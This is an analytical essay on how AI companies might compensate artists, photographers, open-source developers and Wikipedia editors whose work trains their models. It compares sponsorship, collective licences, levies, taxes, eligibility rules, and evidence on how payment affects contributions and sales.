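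Youssuff Quips (2026), in *Wikipedia Turned on its Volunteers. Now it's Coming for its Workers*, calls the service a betrayal of the editors because the Foundation is selling privileged access to work it doesn't own. When Wikimedia Enterprise (2021) announced the service, it gave the Foundation's position that the projects are free for anyone to reuse, including companies. In June 2026, Jimmy Wales said AI companies should "pay their fair share" because their requests cost money to serve, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

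The Foundation has the stronger argument about ownership, since a customer who doesn't want to pay can download the same text. The critic's other complaint seems harder to answer. According to the essay, the Foundation has dismissed several union organisers in the past year, including people on a team that built features for editors. If an institution accepts money because of what volunteers made, the volunteers benefit only through how it spends the money, and they have little say in that.

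### Sponsoring developers

Open-source developers also give their work away, but some of them receive money directly. On GitHub Sponsors, which began in 2019, anybody can pledge a monthly sum to a developer or project. The software stays free for everyone. Nearly all of what individuals give reaches the recipient, because GitHub takes no cut of it.

Sponsorship suits software better than an encyclopaedia because a package often has one or two main maintainers whom sponsors can name, while an article may have hundreds of authors. Sponsorship can also reach people who depend on it. After Adam Wathan described the fall in Tailwind's revenue in January 2026, several companies, including Google's AI Studio team, signed up as sponsors.

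Few projects attract that kind of attention. A developer who wants $60,000 a year from people pledging $5 a month needs 1,000 of them. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that helps businesses pay maintainers, 60 per cent of maintainers said they were unpaid. Packages that other packages rely on are easily overlooked because the person writing the final program may not know about them. Sponsors can also stop at any time, so giving up a salary to rely on them would be risky.

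### Collective licences

A collective licence is one licence covering many rights holders' works, issued by a body that collects the fees and shares them out. Composers have used such bodies for over a century. A songwriter joins a society and authorises it to license her songs. The society sets a price, and a radio station pays one fee for everything the members have written. The society deducts its costs and pays the members according to records of what the station played.

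Music societies have begun to offer the same thing to AI companies. GEMA, the German society that sued OpenAI, published a licensing model in 2024 under which a company would pay 30 per cent of its net income from generating music. Stim, the Swedish society, launched a licence in September 2025 that gives songwriters a share of the AI company's revenue and requires software that traces which songs a generated track draws on. How fairly this divides the money depends on how accurate the tracing is, and current methods make many mistakes.

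A similar licence for pictures would need organisations and records that illustrators mostly lack. Most songwriters who earn much from their songs belong to a society that keeps a register of who wrote what. There is no such register for the drawings on DeviantArt. Radio stations can list the songs they played, but nobody logs which pictures a generator used. In the United States, competition law is also an obstacle, because a society sets one price for people who would otherwise compete. The two biggest American music societies have operated under court supervision since 1941.

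Two partial solutions already exist. In the Nordic countries, the law can extend a society's licence to creators who never joined it, unless they object. This would give an AI developer permission for nearly all pictures of a certain kind, but the society would have to hold money for non-members. DACS, a British society for visual artists, shares out fees for the photocopying of books and magazines among artists who list the publications their work has appeared in. If AI money were shared out this way, an illustrator like Hollie Mengert, who has had commissions from big publishers, would qualify easily, but an artist who sells only through her own website would have nothing to list.

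The share a developer would pay matters less if the group being paid is large. Suppose a society covering 2 million artists collects $50 million a year from AI companies and spends 15 per cent on administration. The average artist would get $21.25 a year. A society for 20,000 professional illustrators that collected $5 million a year and spent the same percentage on administration would pay them an average of $212.50, still well short of a living.

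Some open licences limit the royalties that authors can collect. In version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licence that Wikipedia uses, authors waive, as far as the law allows, royalties for the uses they have permitted. The waiver covers royalties collected through a society, and it covers compulsory schemes if authors can give up the right to be paid under them. So a Wikipedia editor couldn't join a society and start charging for old edits. The licence reserves the right to royalties in all other cases, which leaves room for a claim against a company that broke it. Lawmakers could also create a payment that nobody can waive, as some countries do for the private copying of music and films.

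### Levies and compulsory licences

A levy is a charge set by law, so creators can benefit from it even if they can't refuse the use of their work. Many European countries have for decades charged one on blank discs, phones and other products that people use to copy music at home. The makers pay, and collecting societies distribute the money without anyone having to find out which songs a given phone contains.

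Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, proposed in 2023 to treat generative AI in a similar way. Companies would pay for providing systems whose output can replace human writing, art or music. They would pay whether or not the training was lawful, and nobody would need to trace a picture back to its sources. The money would go to the social and cultural funds that collecting societies run, which give grants for new work, among other things.

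Such a fund suits compensation for lost work better than payment for data. An illustrator who refused every request to train on her pictures could still apply, and she might need the money more than one who had agreed. However, the fund's managers choose who receives money, and they tend to favour artists who know how to write an application. The fund also can't replace all the income of everybody who lost clients.

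In a non-binding resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether creators could be paid for past uses of their work. Parliament rejected a global licence that would let companies train on everything for a flat fee. Many creators want to keep the right to refuse, which such a licence would take away.

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry ministry recommended a compulsory licence for all works that AI developers can lawfully access. Rights holders would not be able to opt out. Developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue, and a government-appointed body would set the rate. A single organisation would collect the royalties and pass them on to creators through their copyright societies. India's main technology industry association objected and wanted a general exception for training instead.

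The Indian plan saves developers from having to search for owners, and it would pay artists like Kelly McKernan for work that companies might otherwise take for free. But McKernan never wanted Midjourney to have the pictures, and the plan would give McKernan no right to refuse. It would better suit people who would gladly have licensed their work but never got an offer.

Compulsory payments could also reach people who share their work openly, if the law provided for it. India's committee focused on copyright owners and their societies, and no such society represents Wikipedia's editors. A share of the payments could instead go to the organisations that maintain shared resources.

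### Taxes on AI companies

Governments could also tax AI companies and spend the proceeds on creators. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see this as an interim measure while courts and legislatures debate AI training, since a tax neither forbids companies to use data nor depends on better tools to trace it. A tax also has a procedural advantage in the United States, where the Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority but needs 60 of its 100 votes for most other laws.

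U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly suggests that technology companies pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. As Faivre and Cen describe them, neither proposal sets money aside for artists. They warn that tax revenue doesn't automatically go to the people a technology has harmed, so a law has to reserve it for them if that is the aim.

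What the government taxes also affects what companies do. Faivre and Cen mention a tax on each training example made by a person rather than generated by a computer. At 1 cent per example, a developer that trains on 100 million human-made pictures would owe $1 million, but it could avoid the tax by training on generated pictures instead. The tax would therefore raise little money for illustrators and make companies less willing to use their work. A tax on profits from generative AI avoids this problem, but it gives companies no reason to treat creators better.

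They also suggest tax credits for companies that pay creators directly. Which companies benefit most depends on how the credit is calculated. Suppose one developer pays a single photo agency $10 million, while another pays 100,000 artists $50 each, or $5 million in all. A credit based on money spent gives the first developer twice as much as the second, but a credit based on the number of creators paid goes almost entirely to the second.

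Companies may also pass the tax on to their customers. Illustrators and photographers who use AI tools would then be paying towards their own compensation.

### How the eligibility rule decides the outcome

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 1 per cent levy would have raised $170 million for the quarter, and the amount each person received would have depended almost entirely on who could claim it.

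This hypothetical example compares an illustrator who has posted 200 pictures, a nurse who has posted 200 photographs of harbours, and a Wikipedia editor who has made a dozen corrections. In this example, 10 million people have contributed a billion items in total, counting each correction as an item, and 50,000 of the contributors qualify as professionals.

| Rule | Illustrator | Nurse | Wikipedia editor |
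|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all contributors | $17 | $17 | $17 |
| Equal payment for each item | $34 | $34 | About $2 |
| Equal shares for professionals only | $3,400 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everything to institutions and shared resources | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

Equal shares are the easiest to defend to someone who thinks the payment is for data, because everybody's work went into the models and nobody has to prove how good it was or what they do for a living. But $17 a quarter would make little difference to anyone's life, and the fund would have to check the identity of 10 million people. The payments would attract fraud, because inventing a contributor costs less than the payment. If checking each claim cost $5, administration would take $50 million of the $170 million.

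Paying by item also has some logic, since people who contribute more items get more money. But it pays the same for a sketch as for a month's work, and it rewards whoever posts the most. A better measure of each item's contribution, such as a Shapley value, would fix this in theory, but nobody can currently calculate one reliably for individuals.

Paying only professionals makes the most sense if the money is meant to replace lost income. An illustrator who gets $3,400 every quarter receives $13,600 a year, enough to keep some people in the trade. If the money were payment for data, excluding a nurse whose work was also used in training would be plainly unfair, but it isn't unfair as compensation, because the nurse has lost no income.

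Institutions could do more with $170 million than most individuals could with $17. The larger sum is about four-fifths of the Wikimedia Foundation's yearly budget, and it could keep an encyclopaedia, a software archive or an open image library running for everyone. Illustrators would earn nothing from it unless an institution commissioned them.

Most governments would probably split the money between the two rules. If half went to all contributors and half to professionals, each contributor would get $8.50 and each professional a further $1,700, which is half what each rule would pay if it applied to the whole fund.

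### Proving that someone is a professional

The $3,400 payment depends on there being only 50,000 professionals, far too few for the whole world. Britain alone may have about that many photographers. If 5 million people worldwide could show that they make a living from writing, art, music or photography, each would get $34. The fund would have to either be much larger or use a much narrower test, and a narrower test would leave out people who live on their work.

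Germany has a social insurance fund for self-employed artists and writers. Members pay about half of their own health, care and pension contributions. The state pays a fifth, and companies that commission creative work cover the rest through a charge on the fees they pay, set at 4.9 per cent in 2026. To qualify, an artist or writer normally has to earn more than €3,900 a year from the work. Beginners are exempt from this minimum for three years, and established members may fall below it twice in six years without losing their place.

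These exceptions cover two of the hardest cases, the recent graduate who has yet to sell much and the established artist whose income has just collapsed. They don't cover an artist whose clients have gone for good. She could lose her place after a third bad year, although by then she would have the strongest claim for lost income. A fund for AI compensation could look at what people earned before image generators arrived, but that would exclude everyone who started later.

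AI could also reduce the German scheme's income, because companies pay the charge on what they pay artists. When a publisher replaces an illustrator with an image generator, it pays no artist's fee and therefore no charge. A levy on AI companies could make up the difference, and the fund already has a list of members and a way of checking them.

Ireland tried another approach in 2022, with a basic income of €325 a week for artists. Applicants had to provide evidence such as membership of a professional body, earnings from their art or a record of exhibitions and publications. More than 8,000 met the conditions, but the government had money for only 2,000, so it chose recipients by lottery.

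## What paying does to contributions and to creators' sales

A fund's payments may change what people make afterwards, whichever eligibility rule it adopts. A company's decision to take work without paying for it may also change what they make.

### Photographers who got nothing

Unsplash is a website where photographers post pictures that anyone may use for free, including commercially. In the summer of 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 of these pictures for training commercial AI systems. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues treated the release as a natural experiment in a working paper first called *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) and later *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*. They compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who didn't. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, so the researchers attributed later differences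 to it.

In the 2025 version, about 4.5 per cent of the photographers in the dataset left the site, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others. The effect on uploads was far larger, with photographers in the dataset posting 37 to 40 per cent fewer new pictures than comparable photographers did.

*How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, adds that the drop grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out and many more people heard about image generators. Many of the photographers also used Instagram, and their activity there didn't change significantly, so they had apparently turned against posting on Unsplash rather than given up photography or moved their pictures elsewhere. The new pictures on Unsplash also became about 4 per cent less varied over three years, a small change compared with the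 fall in uploads.

On Unsplash, professionals cut back more than casual contributors, most likely because they had a living to protect. They may also have followed the news about AI more closely. Differences in openness can't explain the gap, because everyone had posted on the same free terms. Photographers with more pictures in the dataset also reacted more strongly, and some of them were presumably professionals. But on Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that commercial illustrators' uploads held up slightly better than other illustrators'. Pixiv illustrators who stop posting lose subscribers and clients, while professionals who stop giving pictures away on Unsplash lose only some publicity.

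The study can't show whether payment would have kept the photographers posting. They had never charged for these pictures, and what changed in 2020 was how the pictures were used. Some may have wanted a share of the money, and others may have objected to helping build a competitor, however much they were paid.

Unsplash now has a paid service, Unsplash+, whose terms bar AI training, and photographers from the dataset were three times more likely than others to join it. Because Unsplash+ offers both a way to earn money and protection from training, we can't tell which attracted them. A site could test this by offering some photographers only the money and others only the protection.

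Photographers who never gave their pictures away also seem to be showing fewer of them. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026), members who answered the Association of Photographers' survey each had about 9,000 pictures publicly visible on their websites, down from 14,000 a year earlier. That is a fall of 36 per cent, though Videomaker calls it almost 50 per cent. The association thinks fear of scraping is the most likely cause. Different members may have replied in the two years, so this is much weaker evidence than the Unsplash study.

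Volunteers might react differently. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, an economic model Joshua Gans published in 2024, describes people who contribute to a shared resource because they want it to exist, but who are each tempted to leave the work to others. In the model, an AI system trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, which gives people more reason to make contributions that take more effort. The overall quality of the resource rises, although nobody pays the contributors. The growing share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow fits the model, but the collapse in the total number of questions doesn't obviously fit. The contributors in the model also don't mind who profits from their work.

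### Whether money puts volunteers off

Some psychologists and economists expect paying volunteers to do harm through motivation crowding, in which payment weakens a person's other reasons for doing something.

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci asked students to solve puzzles over three sessions and paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second. In every session he left the students alone for a while and timed how long they went on with the puzzles for fun. In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students who had been paid spent less of this time on the puzzles than they had in the first, while the others spent slightly more. He had only 24 students, but many later experiments found something similar for rewards that people expect and have to earn through their performance.

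In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini tested payment in a more realistic setting. Israeli school pupils went from door to door in pairs, collecting for charity. The researchers offered some pairs 1 per cent of what they collected and others 10 per cent, paid from the research budget so that the charity lost nothing. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, pairs on 1 per cent about 154, and pairs on 10 per cent about 219. The 1 per cent commission therefore cut takings by more than a third, and the 10 per cent commission still left them below the unpaid level.

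Many of the payments AI companies could make to volunteers look more like the 1 per cent commission than like a wage. An editor who corrects dates because it's a decent thing to do might feel differently about the work after receiving two dollars for it.

But payment doesn't always have this effect. In the usual version of the theory, rewards crowd out people's own motives when the money feels controlling, and can strengthen those motives when it feels like support or thanks. Paid contributors could also do more work without pay changing anybody's motives. Pay can free up time, since a programmer whose employer sets aside Fridays for an open-source project no longer has to work on it after dinner. It can also attract different people, or go mostly to those who were already keen.

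Open-source software is the best place to look for the effect of pay on contributions, because paid and unpaid people often work on the same projects. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines the results of 41 studies of why people contribute to open-source software and similar projects, such as citizen science and online contests. It reports correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

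| What the studies measured | Correlation with the work people do | Correlation with plans to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Enjoyment | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Wanting to help others | 0.21 | 0.53 |

People with a financial reason to contribute do somewhat more, and money predicts effort about as well as enjoyment does. But the correlation is only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in effort between people. Effort was more strongly related to actual payment (0.34) than to hoping for or wanting money (0.17). The relationship was also much stronger in open-source software (0.32) than in the other projects (0.05), though Omidmand and Nosratabadi call that comparison exploratory.

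The last row of the table supports the idea that pay gives people time to contribute. Wanting to help others predicts whether people say they will keep contributing much better than it predicts the work they actually do. They may not have the time, or they may describe themselves a bit generously in surveys.

Omidmand and Nosratabadi also tested predictions of the crowding theory. If money pushes out enjoyment, people who contribute for money should enjoy the work less, but they enjoyed it slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). The effect of money should also vary more from study to study than the effect of enjoyment, because people in different settings would see the money differently, but it varied less.

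The theory also predicts that enjoyment should matter less to effort when money is on offer. The correlation between enjoyment and effort was 0.10 where a project offered rewards and 0.51 where it didn't, which appears to fit the prediction, but three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article on citizen science, so the gap could easily reflect the kind of project. Omidmand and Nosratabadi set the result aside as an invalid test and conclude that there is no sign of crowding, but that conclusion rests on only two tests, because nobody could run the third properly.

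Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, which makes it hard to detect whether pay crowds out enjoyment. Suppose a company hires the ten keenest of a project's 100 volunteers. Being paid lowers their enjoyment from 9 out of 10 to 8, while the other 90 rate theirs at 6. A survey would find that paid developers enjoy the work more than volunteers, even though pay reduced the paid developers' enjoyment. Detecting the drop would require surveying the same developers before and after a company hires them, as Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend.

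These results are reassuring about grants and salaries for open-source developers. They are less informative about payments for training data, because a salary pays developers for future work and gives them time to do it, while a payment for code written in 2015 does neither. The analysis also measures only the quantity of contributions, and money might affect their quality differently.

### Paying and rewarding Wikipedia editors

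No study has tried paying Wikipedia's editors for AI training, but interviews with editors of its sister project Wikidata show how some volunteers think about companies using their work. Zhang, Houtti and colleagues (2022), in *Working for the Invisible Machines or Pumping Information into an Empty Void?*, interviewed 15 of them. Eleven had no concrete idea who used their contributions or how. Several said they didn't mind. One compared editing to science, where people explore and hope somebody finds the results useful much later. Another said he wouldn't bother if the data went into a void, since he might as well fill in a spreadsheet at home.

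Two of the 15 raised commercial use as a problem. One said that knowing companies may profit and give contributors nothing but credit "can make people hesitate to contribute". Wikidata contributors waive all their rights, so companies don't owe them credit either. The other recalled his "struggle with the idea of creating value for a multi-trillion-dollar company" when he added places to Google's maps.

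This is thin evidence that commercial use drives volunteers away. One editor was talking about other people and the other about a different project, and both were still editing Wikidata. But the researchers mostly recruited very active editors, so anyone who had quit over commercial use was unlikely to be among them. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed.

The two objections call for different remedies. If editors resent getting nothing while a company profits, a payment might help, perhaps even one that goes to the project. If they dislike the thought of working for a big company, paying them would make it worse, because they would then be working for one. Telling editors more about how others use their data could motivate those who worry that nobody uses it, but put off those who worry about Google. The researchers considered publicising only non-profit uses but rejected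 the idea as unethical.

Wikipedia already has rules about paid editing because businesses want flattering articles. In 2013 volunteers discovered that a firm called Wiki-PR had been running hundreds of accounts for paying clients. Since 2014 the site's terms of use have required anyone who receives or expects payment for an edit to disclose their employer and client. English Wikipedia also strongly discourages paid editors from directly changing the articles they are paid to work on, and asks them to suggest changes on the discussion page, where a volunteer can decide whether to make them.

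Wikipedia therefore allows paid writing, with conditions. A foundation that commissioned neutral articles on tropical diseases would have to let its writers' names appear next to its own, and other editors would probably view the articles with some suspicion. If AI companies paid everyone who had ever edited, the money wouldn't buy any particular wording, but an editor who expected another payment next year might arguably have to disclose it. If every editor posted the same disclosure, readers could no longer use it to identify publicity firms.

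Payment for each edit would also reward people for splitting one correction into five.

Two field experiments have rewarded Wikipedia editors with recognition instead of money. Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, and the share still active the following month was about a fifth higher than among similar newcomers without an award. The effect lasted for about a year, even though the awards had no cash value and the editors used pseudonyms. *No Praise Without Effort* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2014) reports that informal awards led to more work only from editors who were already highly productive, and that less active editors who got one were less likely to stay.

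The two experiments covered different people on different terms, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. A newcomer may value an official welcome more than someone who edits twice a year values a badge from a stranger. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that caring about one's reputation correlated with contributing more on sites that display points, ranks or badges (0.35), but not on sites that don't (0.00), though only three samples came from sites without them.

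Some experimental evidence suggests that recognition encourages occasional editors to contribute, but none shows whether cash would help or hurt. The risk that payment weakens people's own motivation would come mostly from small payments to individuals. Paying for servers or better editing tools doesn't put a price on individual corrections, so it's much less likely to change why people make them.

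### How paying for data can cost a creator her sales

Professionals already work for money, so motivation crowding is a minor worry for them. The problem for them is that paying for data can change how a company runs the rest of its business. Luo and colleagues model this with a marketplace that has two creators and an AI system trained on their pictures. The marketplace sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for the AI's, and each creator decides whether to stay.

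Staying costs something, such as the time it takes to maintain a portfolio. If c is that cost and α is the share of revenue that the marketplace passes on, a creator who earns nothing for her data stays only if

α × (revenue from her own sales) ≥ c.

If the marketplace also shares its AI revenue equally among n contributors, she stays if

α × (revenue from her own sales + AI revenue ÷ n) ≥ c.

Suppose staying costs a creator 0.05, creators receive half of the revenue, and there are two contributors. Without payment for data, her pictures must bring in 0.10 for her half to cover that cost. With payment for data, she can stay without selling any pictures if AI revenue is 0.20, because the creators' half is 0.10 and each contributor gets 0.05.

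A marketplace that doesn't pay for data keeps the price of creators' pictures low so that creators sell enough to stay and keep supplying data. Once it shares the AI revenue with them, it no longer needs those sales to keep them, so it can raise the price of their pictures and steer customers to the AI, where it makes more money.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a marketplace that passes on 30 per cent of revenue. The weaker creator's pictures are worth at most $4 to a customer and the stronger one's at most $7, and both are worth less to customers whose tastes differ from the creator's style. The AI's pictures are worth $5.50 to everyone, because customers can ask for exactly what they want. Their formulas give these results for 1,000 customers:

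| | Before the AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | None on sale | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | None | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $52 | $0 | $712 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $260 | $277 | $814 |
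| Marketplace's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain above what they pay | $981 | $621 | $28 |

In the middle column, the weaker creator's 49 sales bring in about $172, and her 30 per cent is $52, exactly what it costs her to stay. The marketplace would like to charge more for the creators' pictures, but any increase would drive her out. In the last column she sells nothing, but the AI earns about $5,090 and her 15 per cent share is $763, far more than she ever made from her pictures.

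In the last column, the two creators lose sales only because the marketplace has changed the price of their own work. The AI is no better and no cheaper than in the middle column. This differs from the usual worry about licensing, which is that it gives developers better data and so better generators.

Either creator could refuse to let the AI train on her pictures, but neither wants to. At these prices, a creator who refused would lose her share of the AI revenue without selling more pictures.

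Customers lose the most. They pay more for the creators' pictures, and the marketplace charges those who switch to the AI exactly what its pictures are worth to them. The creators gain more than the customers and the marketplace lose, and total gains rise by about 5 per cent because more people get a picture that suits them. In this example the marketplace earns about $400 more by not paying creators for training, so it would pay only if the law required it. When staying costs creators more, the marketplace can prefer to pay, because keeping them through sales instead means selling their pictures more cheaply.

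As the AI improves, the marketplace raises the AI's price whether or not it pays for data. If it doesn't pay, the creators' prices and sales stay the same. If it does, the marketplace also keeps raising the price of the creators' pictures, until the AI serves every customer and both creators earn money only from data payments. In the example, this happens once the AI's pictures are worth $7, as much as the stronger creator's.

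### Whether real creators are in that position

The result depends most on the assumption that a creator who leaves takes her data with her. Luo and colleagues say this assumption fits best when training licences come up for renewal or when creators keep making new work. It doesn't fit openly shared work, since a Wikipedia editor who quits leaves every edit behind for anyone to copy. It doesn't fit most illustrators either, because developers have already copied their portfolios and owe them no share of any sales.

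If the marketplace can keep the pictures, it has no reason to protect the weaker creator's sales, even when it pays her nothing for data. It keeps all of the AI revenue but only 70 per cent of the revenue from creators' pictures, so it would rather she sold less. She would lose her customers whether or not it paid her for data, so payment would be almost entirely a gain for her. The model therefore doesn't support the argument that compensation would harm illustrators whose work companies have already scraped.

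Pictures already in the Unsplash dataset stayed there, but photographers could hold back new ones, and many did. A marketplace that depends on new pictures has some reason to look after its photographers, though much less than one that would lose its whole archive if they left.

With only two creators, each also gets a larger share of the AI revenue than they would in a bigger market. Suppose it costs each contributor $50 a month to stay and the marketplace passes on half its revenue. To keep two contributors who sell nothing, the marketplace must earn $200 a month from AI, but to keep a million it must earn $100 million. Shutterstock's fund probably paid out no more than about $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. At current rates, hardly any stock photographer could live on data payments if she lost all her sales.

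Many creators wouldn't need to leave, because keeping old pictures on a site costs nothing. But that also weakens the protection unpaid creators have in the model. If staying cost the weaker creator nothing, the marketplace could let her sales fall to zero without losing her.

Luo and colleagues themselves tested another assumption in the main version of their model, that customers can get exactly the picture they want from the AI without effort. If prompting takes time, the weaker creator can start selling again, but in the example above the effort would have to cost customers more than about $3.60 a picture.

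The model fits stock photographers much better than illustrators who work on commission. A stock agency sets one price for everyone's pictures and can make them less attractive to buyers by raising it. The illustrator Kelly McKernan sets their own fees and deals directly with publishers, so Midjourney can't raise the price of a McKernan book cover. If Midjourney paid McKernan for training data, the payment itself wouldn't reduce whatever commissions McKernan still had.

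A photographer at an agency might reasonably accept the bargain in the last column of the table, since $712 is better than nothing. She would give up her customers for an income that depends on the agency's AI sales and on how it decides to share the proceeds. If the agency later stopped paying, she would have to find customers again. If the agency had to protect her sales instead, she would earn much less but would have a trade she could take elsewhere.

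The model also doesn't show whether she would keep taking photographs. It treats the creators' pictures as given, and Luo and colleagues leave open how lost sales and data payments would affect new work. An agency could find out by paying a randomly chosen group of contributors several times the usual rate for training data and counting their uploads over the following year.
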